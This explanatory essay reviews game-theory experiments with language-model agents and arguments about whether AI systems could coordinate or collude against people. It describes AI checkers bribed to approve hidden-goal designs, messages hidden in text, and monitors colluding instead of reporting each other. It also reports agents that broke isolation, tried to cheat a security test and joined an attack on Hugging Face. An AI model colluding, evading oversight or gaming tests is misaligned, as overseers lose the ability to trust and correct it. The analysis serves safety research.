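Recall seems unlikely to explain everything. Without any mechanism, Tewolde and colleagues' models defected about as consistently in the less famous traveler's dilemma as in the prisoner's dilemma. The newer reasoning models described earlier cooperated whenever cooperation was in their own interest. A model repeating the human results from 2008 should have failed at p = 0.1 and often succeeded at p = 0.9, but none of Huynh and colleagues' five models showed that pattern under the standard prompt. However, these games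 are all in the published literature, so a better test would use payoffs that resemble a famous game but call for a different action.

### Few runs and short-lived models

A perfect record over a few runs proves little about a model's true success rate. A model that succeeds 55 percent of the time would succeed in all of five runs about one time in twenty. The chance of a perfect record is about the same for three runs at a 37 percent success rate and for ten runs at 74 percent.

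Grok's results show that a finding from few games can mislead. In the main experiment, Grok contributed about 6 units more at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.1, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1 percent of the time. When Huynh and colleagues ran the same prompt again, the difference shrank to about 2 units, which could easily be chance, so they did not treat the first result as a response to risk.

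Bad luck can also distort payoffs. Huynh and colleagues used the same ten random draws in every condition, and all ten were below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at a risk of one half or more lost everything. Of the 143 self-play games in which the group missed the target, 96 ended in catastrophe, although about 69 would be expected from the stated risks. To avoid this bias, the researchers reported expected payoffs instead of the sums agents kept.

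Companies replace their models within months, and running the games more times doesn't solve that problem. A general claim about language models based on GPT-4o's play in one-shot games would have been wrong about the five newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Findings about how one change in the rules or the prompt alters behaviour will probably hold for longer than rankings of companies, but researchers still have to check them on new models.

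### Do results in games predict work on real tasks?

If the games measure a lasting tendency to cooperate, their results should help predict how well agents work together elsewhere. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, using 41 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games, usually as two groups of five agents for five rounds, with 50 simulations per game.

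In one experiment, the choice of game mattered far more than the choice of model. Play was close to the best outcome for the group 64 percent of the time in a weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, but only 2.4 percent of the time in a public goods game and 0.5 percent in a commons game. Unlike some earlier experiments, this one found no clear difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

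Kumar and colleagues then had the same models analyse invented datasets on subjects such as animal populations and clinical biomarkers. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on a shared budget of 50 cents to 10 dollars. They wrote code, passed results to one another and produced a scientific report. Across 17,388 simulations, GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

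The table shows how these scores changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher. The estimates control for the other games, model size, three ability benchmarks, whether the model was a reasoning model, and task conditions. Only the completeness figure for the commons game without sanctions could plausibly be zero.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
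|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contribution, public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Amount taken, commons game | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Amount taken, commons game with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Amount withdrawn, team production game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

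In these results, more cooperative models did not consistently do better work. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Those that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but those reports scored lower on quality and completeness.

The only consistent predictor is the amount withdrawn in the team production game, and it doesn't clearly measure selfishness. Ten players can each withdraw up to 10 units from a shared pool to improve their own part of the product. Each player earns 20 units if both groups produce enough, minus whatever that player withdrew. Kumar and colleagues treat large withdrawals as using up a shared resource. But if everyone withdraws the same whole number of units, both groups succeed only when that number is at least 6. Up to that point, withdrawing more lowers a player's own earnings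 but helps everyone. Withdrawals beyond 6 are wasteful.

The large effects for the two commons games also call for caution. Taking more raises predicted quality by 0.651 in one version and lowers it by 0.520 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The games are nearly identical, so models that take a lot in one probably do so in the other, and the effects would mostly cancel out. Large estimates with opposite signs are common when a regression includes two closely correlated measures.

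The evidence is also weaker than it might appear from the number of simulations, because a model's game scores are the same in all of its science runs. The link therefore rests on differences between 41 models. The regression has no separate term for other differences between the models, so its uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues claim only that the games predict performance, not that cooperation causes it. If the predictions are useful, they would save a lot of computing, because one round of all six games typically takes 1.5 minutes and a single science run takes about 10.

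Changing the prompt while keeping the model the same gives a more direct test. When Kumar and colleagues asked agents to consider what the others were thinking, their play in the games moved slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science tasks, the corresponding prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The science tasks also lack the conflict of interest that defines a social dilemma. The agents share a budget and a goal, and none of them earns anything by overspending. Even a reliable link between the games and these tasks would be better evidence about teamwork than about whether agents hold back when they could gain at one another's expense.

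## Why do some writers expect AI systems to coordinate easily?

Some writers expect AI systems to coordinate easily because software may be able to enforce agreements in ways that people can't. Two AI systems might hand everything over to a successor they build together, read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, or predict each other's choices because they are copies. None of these methods requires goodwill. Critics doubt that the methods would work on neural networks, and even if they did, the systems would still have to agree on who gets what.

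These writers use "coordinate" to mean both reaching an agreement and keeping it when an agent would gain by breaking it. Their claim therefore covers cooperation as well as coordination in the narrower sense used so far.

### The claim and its history

The idea of AI systems merging goes back at least to July 2008, when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* to a mailing list. Dai (2008) compared two AI systems with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company must keep watching managers and staff who have aims of their own. Dai argued that AI systems that merged would avoid this problem too, because they could build the new system to pursue exactly the goals they had agreed on.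 He concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

Eleven years later, Dai (2019) returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live among far more capable robots much as retirees live in a foreign country, protected by the laws that the robots use among themselves. Dai replied that robots that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace with one another, so people can't count on sharing that protection. He also saw a problem for AI safety, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and might lose out to rivals that can merge.

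Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that if there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In his view, people would be left out because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so can't join agreements that depend on such reasoning.

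Yudkowsky uses this to argue against having AI systems check one another's work. Suppose one system designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, while the system checking its designs has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the designs. This offer doesn't depend on which goal the checker has. If the checker can verify the commitment, approving the designs serves its goal better than reporting them.

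A more modest version of the argument, which doesn't require AI systems to read each other's code, is that powerful parties often talk to each other more easily than to weaker ones, and the weaker ones lose because they are absent from the talks. European powers divided up Africa among themselves even though they were bitter rivals. AI systems could likewise exchange offers faster than people can follow, or hide messages in ordinary text. But the colonial comparison is selective. Britain and France also spent decades allied with different Native American peoples against each other, so rivalry between powerful parties can give weaker ones some bargaining power, at least for a while.

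### How merging would work

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each owns a factory better suited to the other's product. A factory can make either of these amounts:

| | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI's factory** | 100 | 300 |
| **Staple AI's factory** | 300 | 100 |

Working alone, each AI makes 100 units of the product it wants. If each makes the product the other wants and they swap, both get 300. But an AI that accepts the other's delivery and uses its own factory for itself gets 300 + 100 = 400 and leaves the other with nothing, so the swap is a prisoner's dilemma.

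To merge, the two AIs build a third that maximises ½ × paperclips + ½ × staples, and give it both factories. Each factory can make 300 of the product it is suited to, which adds 150 to the new AI's score, or 100 of the other, which adds 50, so the new AI makes 300 of each. Nobody has to enforce a contract afterwards, because the new AI favours neither side. The two original AIs only have to check its goals while they build it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

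Either AI could still cheat by keeping its factory after the other has handed its own over. The builders can remove this temptation by designing the successor to act only for the AI that hands over its factory if the other doesn't. The paperclip AI can then hand over its factory first without losing anything, and the staple AI would gain nothing by keeping its own.

Systems that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a combined goal. Dai suggested that a trusted third party could verify the rewriting. He also noted that the process might stop before all the systems share one goal, because once only two groups remain, there is no third party left.

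The most common objection is that neural networks contain no explicit goals to average. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a language model's aims, so two such systems may be hardly more able to merge their goals than two people are. Supporters answer that the systems could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The systems could also keep both networks, have each one score every option, and add the scores. Some supporters expect systems that improve themselves to acquire explicit goals eventually, because explicit goals are easier to protect from drift and manipulation.

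These replies support the idea of a joint successor but weaken the case that building one would be easy. Dai's argument assumes each party can check the successor's goals. If the successor is another neural network, its builders face the same problem as today's AI companies, which can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights. Superintelligent systems might solve that problem, but Dai's argument would then depend on their doing so.

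### Programs that read each other

Economists and computer scientists have studied visible code since before the current debate. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 paper by Howard with the basic idea, which Moshe Tennenholtz later made precise. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player in a prisoner's dilemma submit a computer program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs both programs, and each program can read the text of the other. Tennenholtz's example does the following:

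- If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

With the payoffs used throughout, two players who both submit this program get 2 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and nobody enforces a contract. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both players submit a program that always defects, neither gains by switching to another.

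In this example, two programs that behave identically defect against each other if one has an extra space or a renamed variable. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study more robust programs, which run their opponents' programs instead of comparing text and so respond identically to any two that behave the same.

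If each program waits for the result of running the other, neither ever finishes. A program can avoid this by cooperating with a probability of, say, 5 percent, and otherwise simulating the other program's move against it and copying that move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average. The last step is always cooperation, and every earlier step copies it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one earns 3 points 5 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.1 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating.

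Short programs are much easier to read than neural networks. Critics compare reading a network's weights to looking at a brain scan to see whether somebody will keep a promise. The comparison applies less well to Tennenholtz's original program, which works without interpreting the other program. Checking that two files of weights are identical is easy, but the agents in the games above also depend on their instructions and memories, so a useful check would have to cover those too.

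Displayed code can also be fake. In Tennenholtz's game, the computer runs the same texts that it lets the programs compare. An AI that meets another over a network could display a trustworthy program while running a different one. Supporters have suggested two answers:

- Each AI could submit a small negotiating program to a shared machine that reveals only the outcome. This also saves the AIs from exposing their own code.
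- Each AI could rebuild itself from scratch while the other watches.

Both answers assume equipment that each side trusts, and the shared machine can't by itself make the AIs do what their negotiators agreed to. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) classifies ways advanced AI systems might make binding commitments and describes practical problems with these methods.

In some respects, software may even be worse than people at keeping promises. A program that can copy itself to computers around the world might break an agreement and be very difficult to punish, whereas a person has a body, which makes it hard to hide from a court or a creditor.

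### When the other player is a copy

Copies of an AI system may be able to cooperate without exchanging any information. If two exact copies receive the same input and chance plays no part, they make the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, they then either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each. An agent that knows this might cooperate to get 2 points instead of 1.

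The same reasoning can work for systems that are merely similar. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability r, whichever choice that is. If it cooperates, it expects 2r points. If it defects, it expects r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r. Cooperating looks better when

2r > 3 − 2r, or r > 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. The agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do but doesn't cause the copy to do it. According to causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, the agent should still defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. Supporters of easy AI coordination usually reject causal decision theory and expect advanced systems to reject it too.

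Some writers extend the argument to superintelligences with different origins. They think good reasoners will converge on the same correct methods, so each can predict the others by examining its own thinking. Critics reply that people have very similar brains and still cheat one another. Even accurate prediction helps only if the others will cooperate when they predict cooperation in return. Two agents that follow causal decision theory will both defect even if they can predict each other perfectly.

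Agents that think alike can also have different interests. In one thought experiment, billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann run on servers and work for different people. Some sceptics expect that most copies would side with their employers rather than with one another. If each copy wants its own employer to prosper, their goals conflict even though their minds are nearly identical.

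Copies that serve the same person avoid this conflict. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies of one system, all loyal to a single person, could profitably run far more of the economy than any company does now. They wouldn't need explicit goals or a special decision theory. But these copies face no social dilemma. They would be acting together for whoever controls them, which is a different danger from rival systems allying against humanity.

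### Dividing the gains

Even perfect enforcement doesn't determine how players divide the gains. Tennenholtz proves that programs that read each other can support any result the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others can hold it to, which is 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. The result can be unequal. For example, if matching programs make one player cooperate 75 percent of the time and the other always cooperate, the first expects 2.25 points and the second 1.5. This is an equilibrium because a player who submits a different program gets at most 1.

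The second player would prefer a program with the roles reversed. If each player submits the program it prefers, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 point.

Merging has a similar problem with the choice of weights. In the factory example, suppose the successor gives equal weight to paperclips and staples, and a new technique then multiplies paperclip output by ten at both factories. The successor now scores most by making 4,000 paperclips and no staples, although the staple AI could have made 100 staples alone. If the staple AI had foreseen this, it would have demanded a larger weight or a guaranteed minimum.

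Within two months of his original message, Dai (2008) described a related difficulty in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He points out that two AIs may be unwilling to merge into a system that is rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory, yet willing to merge into one that isn't. For example, if a prize can't be shared, both AIs might accept a successor that tosses a coin for it. But a system that maximises a weighted average never strictly prefers the coin toss to both possible outcomes, so its goals would never require it to toss the coin.

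Supporters mostly regard enforcement as the bigger obstacle. Suppose two countries know that the stronger would win a war with 90 percent probability, and that fighting would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save this money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the winner, with the stronger country winning on nine of the ten sides. But if nobody can enforce the result, the stronger country will fight anyway when it loses the roll. The weaker country's chance of being conquered then rises from 90 to 99 percent, so it should refuse the deal. With reliable enforcement, both countries would gain from it.

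Bargaining looks easy in the example because both sides already agree on the odds of winning. Two rivals who each expect to win may find no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Advanced AI systems might be better than people at proving their strength to each other, but no one has shown that they would be.

### Would competition protect people?

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, describes Yudkowsky as claiming that all advanced AI systems would naturally merge into one. He calls this implausible but doesn't examine the methods proposed for this. He argues more broadly that competition limits the harm powerful parties can do. An employer can't exploit workers too badly if they can move to another, and an army has to reckon with all the armies that might oppose it. Hanson expects AI systems to face AI competitors in the same way, and people to have AI advisers to help them.

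Writers who expect AI systems to coordinate easily reply that competition among these systems protects people only if the systems don't collude. That is true, but it doesn't show that they would collude. Even if AI systems could all gain from an agreement against people, one of them might gain more by siding with people against the others, depending on what each side can offer and how reliably it can keep its promises.

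In another reply to Yudkowsky, the writer accepts that AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people, but expects the ability to grow gradually. People would then notice small-scale collusion and could respond before it became dangerous. Parties of unequal strength also often find that they lose less by living under a common law than by fighting. But gradual progress can still end with systems that act as a single agent, and none of these arguments shows how much warning people would get.

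### Which parts concern present systems?

The argument from copying already applies somewhat to language models, because companies run many copies of the same weights. The modest argument from faster communication does too. Current models can also write short programs for others to read, and researchers have begun to test how models play when they can see each other's programs.

The arguments about AI systems merging, or different neural networks verifying each other's promises, concern systems far more capable than today's language models. Yudkowsky is explicitly discussing superintelligences, and he says that verifying the designer's commitment "excludes human-level intelligences". Dai's argument requires systems that can build a successor and confirm what it will pursue. The claim that different systems would converge on the same reasoning also assumes that they reason far better than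 people do.

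## How far do the simulations bear on whether AI systems would coordinate easily?

The simulations give good reason not to assume that AI systems would coordinate easily, but they are weak evidence that advanced systems would find it hard. Many agents defect because the rules give a selfish player no better option, and the writers who expect easy coordination think AI systems could change those rules. When researchers let language models read one another's strategies before play, conditional cooperators often did well, although the software forced each model to play the strategy it had shown. Outside the games, hundreds of AI agents worked together without permission in July 2026, but their interests may not have conflicted much.

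### From simulation to forecast

Research on these games mostly asks how to make agents cooperate, rather than whether AI systems would combine against people. A sceptic about easy coordination therefore has to build the argument from its results, roughly like this:

1. Language-model agents often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain by it.
2. At least some of these failures have causes that more advanced systems may share.
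3. So nobody should assume that advanced AI systems would coordinate easily.

The argument is strongest when it relies on failures that selfish incentives can't explain. GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, where the players' interests align. Models also made poor use of reputations, although a selfish player can gain by building a good one. The games are also easy compared with anything AI systems would have to agree on in the real world, since the rules are short and exact and the agents choose among a few actions. Agents that play a two-action game badly would have to improve a great deal before they could agree on how to divide up an economy.

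This conclusion is modest. It answers people who infer easy coordination from intelligence alone, but it barely touches Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligences.

To safely have AI systems check one another on the assumption that they would fail to collude, we would need them to fail reliably. If two agents collude on 5 percent of occasions, and the occasions are independent, the chance that they collude at least once in a hundred occasions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. A cooperation rate that looks low in a game could therefore be far too high for an overseer. However, the overseer might learn of the danger from the many occasions when one agent reported the other.

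The evidence that agents fail to cooperate may also be weaker than it looks. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that before researchers draw conclusions from a simulation, they should check whether its results hold when the setup changes. One of its case studies keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the format of the agents' personas and memory and the framing of the instructions. Results that depend on such details are a poor basis for predicting how future systems will behave.

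### Do more capable agents cooperate more?

Better reasoning can raise cooperation in one game and lower it in another, because it should remove mistakes but not conflicts of interest. In the fishery, overfishing often hurts the agent that does it, so better foresight helps. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a more capable agent told to maximise its own points will defect more reliably.

The models' written reasons support this reading. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each agent's reasoning for fifteen kinds of justification. In the games without a mechanism, almost no agent appealed to trust or the welfare of the group. When the agents had contracts, mediators or repeated play, they most often justified cooperating by their own payoff and by what would be stable in equilibrium. The written reasons may not have caused the choices, but they are consistent with them. Selfish reasoning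 seems to have led the models to defect under one set of rules and cooperate under another, so their defection in one-shot games is weak evidence of what they would do if they could bind one another.

Agents may also cooperate when theory predicts they won't. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and described a situation where both sides could gain. Most models could play the best response to a stated payoff function when told to, which suggests they didn't cooperate simply because they couldn't find the selfish move. Yao and colleagues caution that their results depend on the prompt and the model.

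Some fairly recent models still make mistakes, as GPT-5.2 does in the stag hunt, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt that AI systems would coordinate easily. But OpenAI has released newer models since, and further training seems more likely to remove such mistakes than to remove conflicts of interest.

### What happens when agents can read each other's strategies?

The case for easy coordination rests largely on the idea that AI systems could bind themselves to agreements, but agents in most of the games can't do this. This is probably the largest gap in the sceptical argument, because contracts restored most of the lost cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' games, where software enforced them. Rival AI systems would need their own way to enforce agreements. One option is to make their code visible to each other, which researchers can already test with language models.

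Before language models, programs were bad at analyzing each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters instead of requiring exact proofs about what a program will do.

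Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, predicting correctly 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

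Would 88 percent be accurate enough to sustain cooperation? Suppose two agents play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used throughout, and each submits a program that cooperates if it judges the other program to be honest. Suppose also that each program judges honest and defecting opponents correctly 88 percent of the time. Two honest programs then cooperate with probability 0.88 each, and the payoff formula given at the start, 1 + 2q − p, gives each of them

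1 + 2 × 0.88 − 0.88 = 1.88 points.

A program that always defects goes undetected by an honest one 12 percent of the time, so its average payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.12 = 1.24. Honesty therefore yields a higher payoff than constant defection, and it still would if the honest programs caught only 60 percent of defectors.

This calculation treats errors as random. The strategies in the library presumably weren't designed to fool a reader, but an agent that gains by looking honest could keep changing its program until the other side misjudged it. Accuracy against programs written to deceive is what matters, and this test doesn't measure it.

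### Agents that write programs for each other

In a second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves. Each contest had ten stages. In every stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. Between stages, each agent could study the results and the code its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

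All three kinds of agent generally earned the most when paired with agents told not to exploit anyone. The other two kinds exploited these agents only moderately. Deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. They also became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as the agents found that versions of tit-for-tat were hard to exploit. Tit-for-tat ignores the opponent's code, so the cooperation in this experiment may have come more from repeated play than from transparency. The main results don't compare these agents with ones that could not see code, which would have separated the two effects.

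Glass's game has no repeated rounds. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either split them equally with a recipient or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short text that everyone can read. Claude Opus 4.6 judges what the dictator's text implies for that particular recipient. Glass entered nine strategies and had each one play every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The table shows five of the nine.

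| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but doesn't share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

The three highest-scoring strategies all depend on how the recipient treats others. Glass concludes that a self-interested player who expects rational opponents should choose conditional cooperation. In this game, however, sharing requires little sacrifice. Because each extra unit is worth less than the last, a dictator who keeps everything gains 0.68 points, while the recipient loses 3.43. Universal selfishness also remains an equilibrium, since no strategy earns more than Selfish when everyone else is selfish.

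When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would, so the text is consistent with both sharing and with both refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. So did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings that all three judged. This is modest evidence for easy coordination, because models from two companies picked the same one of two possible solutions, though none of them had anything to lose by choosing it.

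The judge also applies every text faithfully, whereas an agent acting for itself could publish Mirror's text and then keep all 60 units. Glass's experiment therefore tests whether models can recognise a conditional promise, but not whether an agent would keep one.

### How much does an agent have to reveal?

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that seeing part of another agent's program may not help. If an agent can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other agent but defects, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The other agent goes on cooperating, so the replacement raises the first agent's payoff from 2 to 3. For players who don't randomise, if both can do this in every situation, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if neither could see any of the other's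 program. Behavioural tests have the same weakness whenever a system can tell a test from a real situation.

At the other extreme, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that even full visibility can have surprising results. A program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with a copy of itself if both can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues show what happens when the same program meets one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Neither finds the proof it is searching for, so the first defects and the second cooperates. The second gets nothing, although it could read every line of the first program's code.

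Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues report prisoner's dilemma experiments in which greater transparency raised both the level of cooperation that players could sustain in equilibrium and the level that survived replicator dynamics. They argue that cooperation between AI agents used to monitor one another would be collusion, so it matters how much such agents can learn about each other. The players in these experiments were formal programs that search for proofs, and language models might use partial information quite differently.

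Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe language models whose "programs" are prompts written by people. The prompt is the easiest part to disclose, but it doesn't determine what a model will do. When Huynh and colleagues told Grok 4.20 that only its own payoff mattered, it kept contributing to a pool that could benefit nobody. A partner would need to know which model it was dealing with as well as the prompt, and would need some assurance that both had been disclosed truthfully.

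### Do the agents want the same thing?

Copies of a model working on one task may face only a coordination problem, so their results in public goods games could understate their ability to work together. The naming games, in which whole groups settled on one letter, are a closer comparison.

Outside the games, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The research nonprofit METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

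This was a social dilemma only if an agent did better by holding back. Many of the agents had an impossible task in a security test and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. A method that worked for everyone would have been a public good, so an agent pursuing only its own score had a reason to let the others find it. Some agents instead risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Duclaux and colleagues describe such behaviour as apparently irrational for the individual agent. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, called it "rational sacrifice".

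The sacrifice may have been small. Wijk and colleagues describe agents recruiting volunteers from among those with little budget left for their own tasks, and one recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose. They also report that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". If the agents valued one another's success, helping may not have been a net loss for them, in which case they faced no dilemma. The incident is therefore better evidence that AI agents can organise around a common aim than that they can overcome a conflict of interest.

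The behavior that Wijk and colleagues studied counts against the expectation that large groups of agents will fail to coordinate. Nobody had asked these agents to work together, yet they divided up the work and developed rules for using shared resources. They also duplicated effort and sometimes came into conflict, and they never found a general way to cheat the test during the period studied.

It is unclear how far the incident generalises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that found one another were a minority. The models all came from OpenAI, and one of its internal models played the main part. Collusion between rival systems would require agreement among agents that different companies have trained for different purposes, which this incident does not show.

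### Which agents would spread?

The agents that people use most in the future may differ from the average agent in today's experiments, because users and companies will keep some kinds and drop others. The rules of the setting affect which kinds do well. In Tewolde and colleagues' replicator dynamics, cooperation spread when agents could use contracts and shrank when they had no mechanism to support cooperation.

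Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the same calculation to their three kinds of program-writing agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle either on agents told not to exploit anyone or on agents told to deceive. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Agents told only to maximise their payoff took over this game from every starting mixture. The agents could read each other's programs in both games, so visible code doesn't by itself ensure that cooperative agents win. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is simple to write, whereas a conditional strategy for the Coin Game has to track positions on the grid.

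In Glass's game, selfish strategies almost disappeared under strong selection, but which cooperators survived depended on the starting mixture of strategies. From about 80 percent of random starting points, strategies that deny help to selfish players took over, and players who shared with everyone died out. From the rest, players who shared with everyone survived because enough others refused to share with anyone who exploited them. In both cases, the agents did not need to agree on a norm beforehand.

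Selection for cooperation among AI systems needn't benefit people. Trading agents that keep their agreements are useful to the people they work for. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that when two agents are assigned to check each other, and each is tempted to report the other, keeping quiet is the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma. The overseer wants both agents to defect by reporting each other. A company that removes the colluding agents it catches may end up with agents that report each other, or with agents that hide their collusion better. The calculations above leave out this pressure because their agents spread according to what they earn from one another, and no overseer removes any of them.
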